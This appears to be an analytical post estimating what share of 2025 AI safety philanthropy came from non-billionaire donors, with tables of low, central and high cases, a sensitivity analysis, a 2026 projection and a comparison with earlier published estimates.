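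Pledgers can also report money that no charity has received yet, such as deposits in donor-advised funds. Whitfield left gifts to these funds and to unnamed recipients out of GWWC's breakdown by cause, and assumed they were split among causes in the same way as the other gifts. Here, a deposit in a donor-advised fund counts only when the fund pays an AI safety charity. Older accounts also paid charities in 2025, and the assumption is that these payments offset the 2025 deposits that had not yet been paid out.

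### Direct gifts to charities

Campaigns by MIRI, Mox and Lightcone account for about $5.5 million. Subtracting the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) $661,000 grant to Lightcone leaves $4.8 million. Some of that remainder came from billionaires, employers or other institutions, and some is already in GWWC's records. Nobody has published those amounts, so the central case subtracts a fifth, which leaves $3.8 million.

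The low case also excludes donations that went to Lightcone's conference venue. Of the $3.1 million that Lightcone Infrastructure received in donations, about $1.7 million paid for the discussion site LessWrong and other projects, $400,000 covered the venue's shortfall for the year, and $1 million paid mortgage interest deferred from 2024. Someone who doesn't consider a conference venue AI safety work would count only 55% of the gifts, which lowers the total for the three campaigns to about $3 million.

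There is much less information about everyone else. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names only institutions as FAR.AI's main supporters, including a policy research centre and a fund backed by AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our funding* mentions smaller gifts from individuals but lists only donations of $70,000 or more, so twenty gifts of $69,000, nearly $1.4 million in total, would not appear. At the small end, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict and cooperation between AI systems, hoped to raise $400,000 towards its 2026 budget.

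The central case assumes that 40 other charities each received $50,000 from non-billionaires, or $2 million in total. That brings direct gifts to about $6 million. The high case assumes that the 40 charities received $150,000 each, that SFF paid only half of its Lightcone grant, and that all of the remaining campaign total counts toward N. The result is about $11 million.

### Pooled funds and advised donors

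The funds and advisers in this part moved nearly $80 million, but they don't publish how much of it came from billionaires. The percentages and dollar amounts in this table are all assumptions.

| Money from non-billionaires | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), $15 million | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Manifund without AISTOF's gifts, $4.1 million | 25% | 50% | 100% |
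| Longview without its public fund, $58.5 million | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Coefficient Giving's other AI donors | $0 | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Founders Pledge members | $0 | $1 million | $3 million |

AISTOF and Manifund come to $2.5 million in the low case, about $6 million in the central case and $13 million in the high case. AISTOF's size is an estimate because Moore thought the fund was probably still distributing more than $10 million a year but couldn't confirm it for 2025.

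The estimate uses a higher percentage for AISTOF than for Longview because an older description of AISTOF listed a minimum donation of $100,000 a year, while Longview looks for clients who can give $1 million. Longview's 15% is still a modest assumption, since it comes to $8.8 million, which 35 people could supply by giving $250,000 each. In the low case, a dozen such donors would be enough.

If 20 of Coefficient Giving's advised donors gave $250,000 each, they would have given $5 million in total. The central case includes only half of that, since some of the donors may be billionaires and others may have given through Longview or AISTOF. The high case includes the full $10 million that the 20 donors would have given at $500,000 each.

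Founders Pledge moved about $300 million in 2025. According to its *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, the organisation's catastrophic-risk programme concentrated that year on competition between the United States, Russia and China, so AI was not the main subject. The high case assigns AI safety 1% of the $300 million.

Longview, Coefficient and Founders Pledge together add about $3 million in the low case, $12 million in the central case and $31 million in the high case.

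### The share

Published figures for the large and pooled funds give a 2025 total of between $475 million and $600 million. The estimate assumes $540 million, which is about the middle of that range.

The $540 million already contains part of N, including money from Longview's clients and from donors to AISTOF and Manifund, and about $2 million that people gave to LTFF and Longview's public fund, mostly through GWWC. Adding all of N would count this money twice, so only the rest is added.

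| $ million | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and pledge gifts | 4.5 | 9 | 17 |
| Direct gifts to charities | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Individuals' money in pooled funds | 2.5 | 6 | 13 |
| Advised donors under $1 billion | 3 | 12 | 31 |
| **N** | **13** | **33** | **72** |
| Large and pooled funds | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Part of N not in those funds' figures | 5.5 | 16 | 39 |
| **Total (N + L)** | **545.5** | **556** | **579** |
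| **Share** | **2.4%** | **5.9%** | **12.4%** |

In the central case L is the total minus N, or $523 million.

A cruder calculation gives similar results. If L is $554 million, the summer 2026 total for the large and pooled funds, then an N of $15 million gives a share of 2.6% and an N of $50 million gives 8.3%.

The total also passes a rough check against a different source. Moore estimated that effective giving organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, with about 30% ($600 million) going to catastrophic risks. Adding $45 million for Macroscopic and AISTOF, which Moore couldn't include, and $30 million for the Longview gifts that Moore seems to have left out gives $675 million. AI safety would then be about 80% of all catastrophic-risk money, which is high but believable given how much of Coefficient's money goes to AI.

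The low and high columns are unlikely, because each requires every guess to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors in the four parts were independent, they would partly cancel out. Combining them as the square root of the sum of squares gives

33 + √(8² + 5² + 7² + 19²) ≈ 55

at the upper end and about 22 at the lower end, or a share of 4% to 10%. But the errors aren't fully independent. If there are more multimillionaires interested in AI safety than the central case allows for, the pooled funds and the advisers would probably both have more of them. A range of 3% to 11% allows for some of that.

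### How far each choice moves the answer

The next table changes one thing at a time and leaves everything else as it is in the central case.

| Change | New share | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All of Longview's, AISTOF's and Manifund's money goes into N | 17.2% | +11.3 |
| Only donors giving under $10,000 count | 0.4% | −5.5 |
| Anthropic staff gave another $34 million | 11.4% | +5.4 |
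| SFF's money goes into N | 11.2% | +5.2 |
| Company and government spending goes into the total | 3.7% | −2.3 |
| Half of Coefficient's AI grants are missing from its list | 3.8% | −2.2 |
| One more non-billionaire gave $10 million | 7.6% | +1.7 |
| Non-billionaires supplied 30% of Longview's money | 7.5% | +1.6 |
| Non-billionaires supplied 5% of Longview's money | 4.9% | −1.1 |
| Large and pooled funds gave $475 million | 6.7% | +0.8 |
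| Large and pooled funds gave $600 million | 5.4% | −0.6 |
| Coefficient made another $27 million of unpublished grants | 5.7% | −0.3 |

The first row counts all funding from these three organisations as money from non-billionaire donors. This is wrong, since some of their donors are surely billionaires, but it is an easy mistake to make when a list of funders does not record wealth.

The small-donor row uses an old pattern from the EA Survey, in which people who gave under $10,000 supplied about 15% of the money. Applying that share to platform and direct gifts gives $2.3 million. This may be too low, because someone who gave $15,000 to charity in total but only $5,000 of it to AI safety would count as a small donor here. Doubling the figure would still leave the share below 1%. This row makes by far the largest proportional change in the table, dividing the answer by about 14.

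For SFF, the change adds about $29 million to N and nothing to the total. Tallinn was very probably a billionaire by late 2025, so this row matters mainly to readers who use a different cutoff or study earlier years.

Company and government spending is much harder to estimate. McAleese put four companies' safety spending at $32 million a year when Anthropic had 164 employees. By the end of 2024 it had about 940. If safety spending at all four companies had grown as fast as Anthropic's staff, it would have reached about $183 million. The row also includes McAleese's $11 million for academic research and $20 million for industry grant programmes, plus about $130 million for Britain, as if it had spent the equivalent of its 2023 announcement again in 2025. All of these are assumptions, and the academic figure is especially uncertain because McAleese's own range for it was $220,000 to $64 million.

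The row for half of Coefficient's grants is an extreme case. Coefficient's own totals for 2025 make a gap of around $27 million much more likely. Adding that amount to L lowers the share by only 0.3 points, while adding a single missing $10 million donor to N raises it by 1.7 points.

### The same giving in 2026

The share can fall even if non-billionaires give as much as before. The summer 2026 forecast put large and pooled funds at $1.78 billion for the year. If non-billionaires again gave $15 million, their share would be 0.8%, down from 2.6% in 2025.

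With the central estimate and the newer forecast of $1.85 billion, the share falls from 5.9% to 1.8%. This happens even if individual donors give the same amount, because total funding is larger.

Giving will probably grow, though. Longview expects to move $200 million for AI in 2026, up from $60 million, and AISTOF may go from $15 million to $40 million. If non-billionaires keep supplying 15% of Longview's money and 25% of AISTOF's, N rises to about $60 million, but the share still falls by nearly half, to 3.2%.

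Small donors won't change the estimate much in either direction. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* had more than 2,000 contributors and granted a little over $3.5 million in about four years before it closed to new donations. If all those donors stopped giving, N would fall by at most about $1.5 million a year.

### Gifts from employees of AI companies

Employees of AI companies could push the share back up. In 2026, another $83 million from Anthropic's staff would restore the share to 5.9%, if other non-billionaires gave the same $33 million and L didn't grow further. That is only about 0.4% of the value of the shares that staff have pledged to charity, at the price on 23 November.

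In practice, staff would need to give somewhat more, because Anthropic adds between one and three shares for each share an employee gives, and the company's shares belong in L. If the match averages 2.3 to one and the same fraction of it goes to AI safety, staff would have to give about $97 million.

The effect for 2025 depends on gifts that nobody has measured. The $34 million in the sensitivity table is what AI safety groups would have received if 1% of the shares now pledged had reached them at the September 2025 price. Some of it could already be in the central estimate, because a few people who gave through Longview or AISTOF probably work at Anthropic. The row adds all $34 million to the central estimate, so it overstates the change if there is any overlap.

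Over a longer period, the estimate depends heavily on how much employees own. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future gifts to the field, uses a cautious figure of $10.9 billion for the Anthropic employees' pool and also tests $60 billion. The pool is 3.5% of the model's $310.7 billion in total assets in the first case, and 17% of $359.8 billion in the second. If every pool paid out at the same rate and sent the same fraction to AI safety, these percentages would also be roughly the employees' share of new AI safety funding.

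The model's headline result of $6.84 billion a year for AI safety, on a strict definition, excludes employees. It includes only the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, both of which belong in L under the definitions used here. Next to a sum like that, $33 million would be about 0.5%. So a forecast that the field is about to receive billions can imply either a collapse in the non-billionaire share or a large increase, depending on whether the forecaster counts employees.

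The model's base case has a jump in 2028, which is roughly what one would expect if founders can't sell most of their shares until late 2027. Many employees can sell earlier, so non-billionaires' share of funding might rise briefly before money from the larger fortunes arrives.

### Why published estimates differ

Published figures imply shares between about 2% and 25%, but they describe different years and different groups of people.

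| Estimate | Year | Non-billionaire or "other" gifts, $ million | Total, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, everyone except Open Philanthropy | 2019 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| EA Survey, scaled up | 2019 | 1.7–5.25 | 65–68 | 2.6%–7.7% |
| McAleese, without LTFF | 2023 | 2 | 82 | 2.4% |
| Abramovitch, all effective altruism causes | 2023 | 15 | 778 | 2% |
| A reader's forecast | 2024 | 4 | 189 | 2% |
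| Central estimate | 2025 | 33 | 556 | 5.9% |

The two figures for 2019 are mostly compatible. Todd's $10 million includes money from Tallinn and any other large funder apart from Open Philanthropy. If half of it came from them, the other $5 million came from smaller donors. Open Philanthropy's public list has $63 million of AI grants for that year, which brings the total to $73 million and the smaller donors' share to 6.8%, within the survey's range. The estimates still differ on whether the field received $40 million or over $60 million in 2019, which probably depends on how one dates and labels a few very large grants.

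The share depends just as much on the year. McAleese's $2 million was 2.4% of AI safety funding in 2023 but would be 0.4% in 2025, so the 2.4% figure is wrong today even if it was accurate for 2023.

Timing within a year can also change the estimate. Longview had directed over $50 million in 2025 by 19 November, according to *Join 2000 People Donating Through the ECF*, while one of its staff put its AI giving alone at over $60 million for the full year. Using the November figure for AI would miss about a sixth of the money, or more, because the $50 million also includes nuclear work. MIRI received its anonymous $2.9 million donation in January 2026. If the donor was not a billionaire and had given a few weeks earlier, the 2025 share would be 6.4% instead of 5.9%.

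Much of the remaining gap comes from differences in what the estimates count. For 2024, McAleese counted $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, while Coefficient later reported $168 million, partly because it included security work and training. The same $2 million from individuals would be about 2% of McAleese's 2024 philanthropic total and under 1% of the later total.

Even people connected to the same organisation can disagree about what counts as AI safety. Longview runs a fund for work on digital sentience, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The grantmaker who manages it wrote in a discussion of Longview's work that preventing an AI takeover was a consideration but not the fund's main goal. The fund would therefore count in a tally of everything Longview's AI team supports but not in a strict tally of AI safety funding.

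The central estimate is also much higher than McAleese's in dollars. The next table breaks the difference into steps, with the 2025 total fixed at $556 million.

| Step | N, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's figure for GWWC members | 1 | 0.2% |
| The same percentages, applied to what GWWC's donors record now | 3.5 | 0.6% |
| Platform data and a larger part for AI | 7.6 | 1.4% |
| National platforms | 9 | 1.6% |
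| Direct gifts to charities | 15 | 2.7% |
| Individuals' money in pooled funds | 21 | 3.8% |
| Advised donors under $1 billion | 33 | 5.9% |

The middle estimate is higher than McAleese's partly because giving has grown. GWWC's recorded donations rose from $22.7 million in 2021 to more than $80 million. The second reason is closer to a disagreement about facts, since McAleese assumed that a little under half of the long-term money went to AI and the middle estimate uses three quarters. The rest of the difference comes from counting direct gifts by people McAleese mostly left out, which replace McAleese's separate line of "at least" $1 million for other individuals. Counting only people who use donation websites gives $9 million.

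Some tallies miss donors because they rely on grant databases. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined those of EA Funds, GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and SFF. It showed GiveWell's grants apparently falling, although GiveWell's own reports suggested that it raised about $300 million a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. The compiler wondered whether gifts made directly to charities were missing. Tallies of AI safety funding could easily have the same gap, since a donor who uses an adviser may pay a research group directly and never appear in a grant database.

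Double counting can raise or lower the share, depending on whether the duplicated money is attributed to non-billionaire individuals or to other funders. The amounts are small for LTFF but would be large for Longview.

Some of the differences between estimates come from which large donors they include, not from how they define the category. Todd added up the medium-sized donors he knew about, and the EA Survey could only include people who answered it. One person giving several million dollars can outweigh everyone on another estimator's list, so missing a single donor can matter a lot. Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025. If a few non-billionaires account for part of that increase, an estimate that was accurate for 2024 could be too low for 2025.

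There are also a few real disagreements about facts:

- **Tallinn's wealth before 2025.** Press estimates disagree about whether he was already a billionaire in 2023. His Anthropic stake and its value at the time would settle this. It could change the 2023 share from under 5% to at least 37%.
- **Coefficient's unpublished grants.** People who compile grant data thought half might be missing for 2025. Coefficient's later totals point to a much smaller gap.
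- **AI's part of catastrophic-risk gifts.** Going from three quarters to half would lower the middle estimate for GWWC's donors from $7.6 million to about $5 million.

The most important unknown is the wealth of advisers' clients, and nobody outside the advisers has made a serious claim about it. Two people who agree on every definition and every other number in the estimate will still get 4.9% and 7.5% if one thinks non-billionaires supplied 5% of Longview's money and the other thinks 30%.
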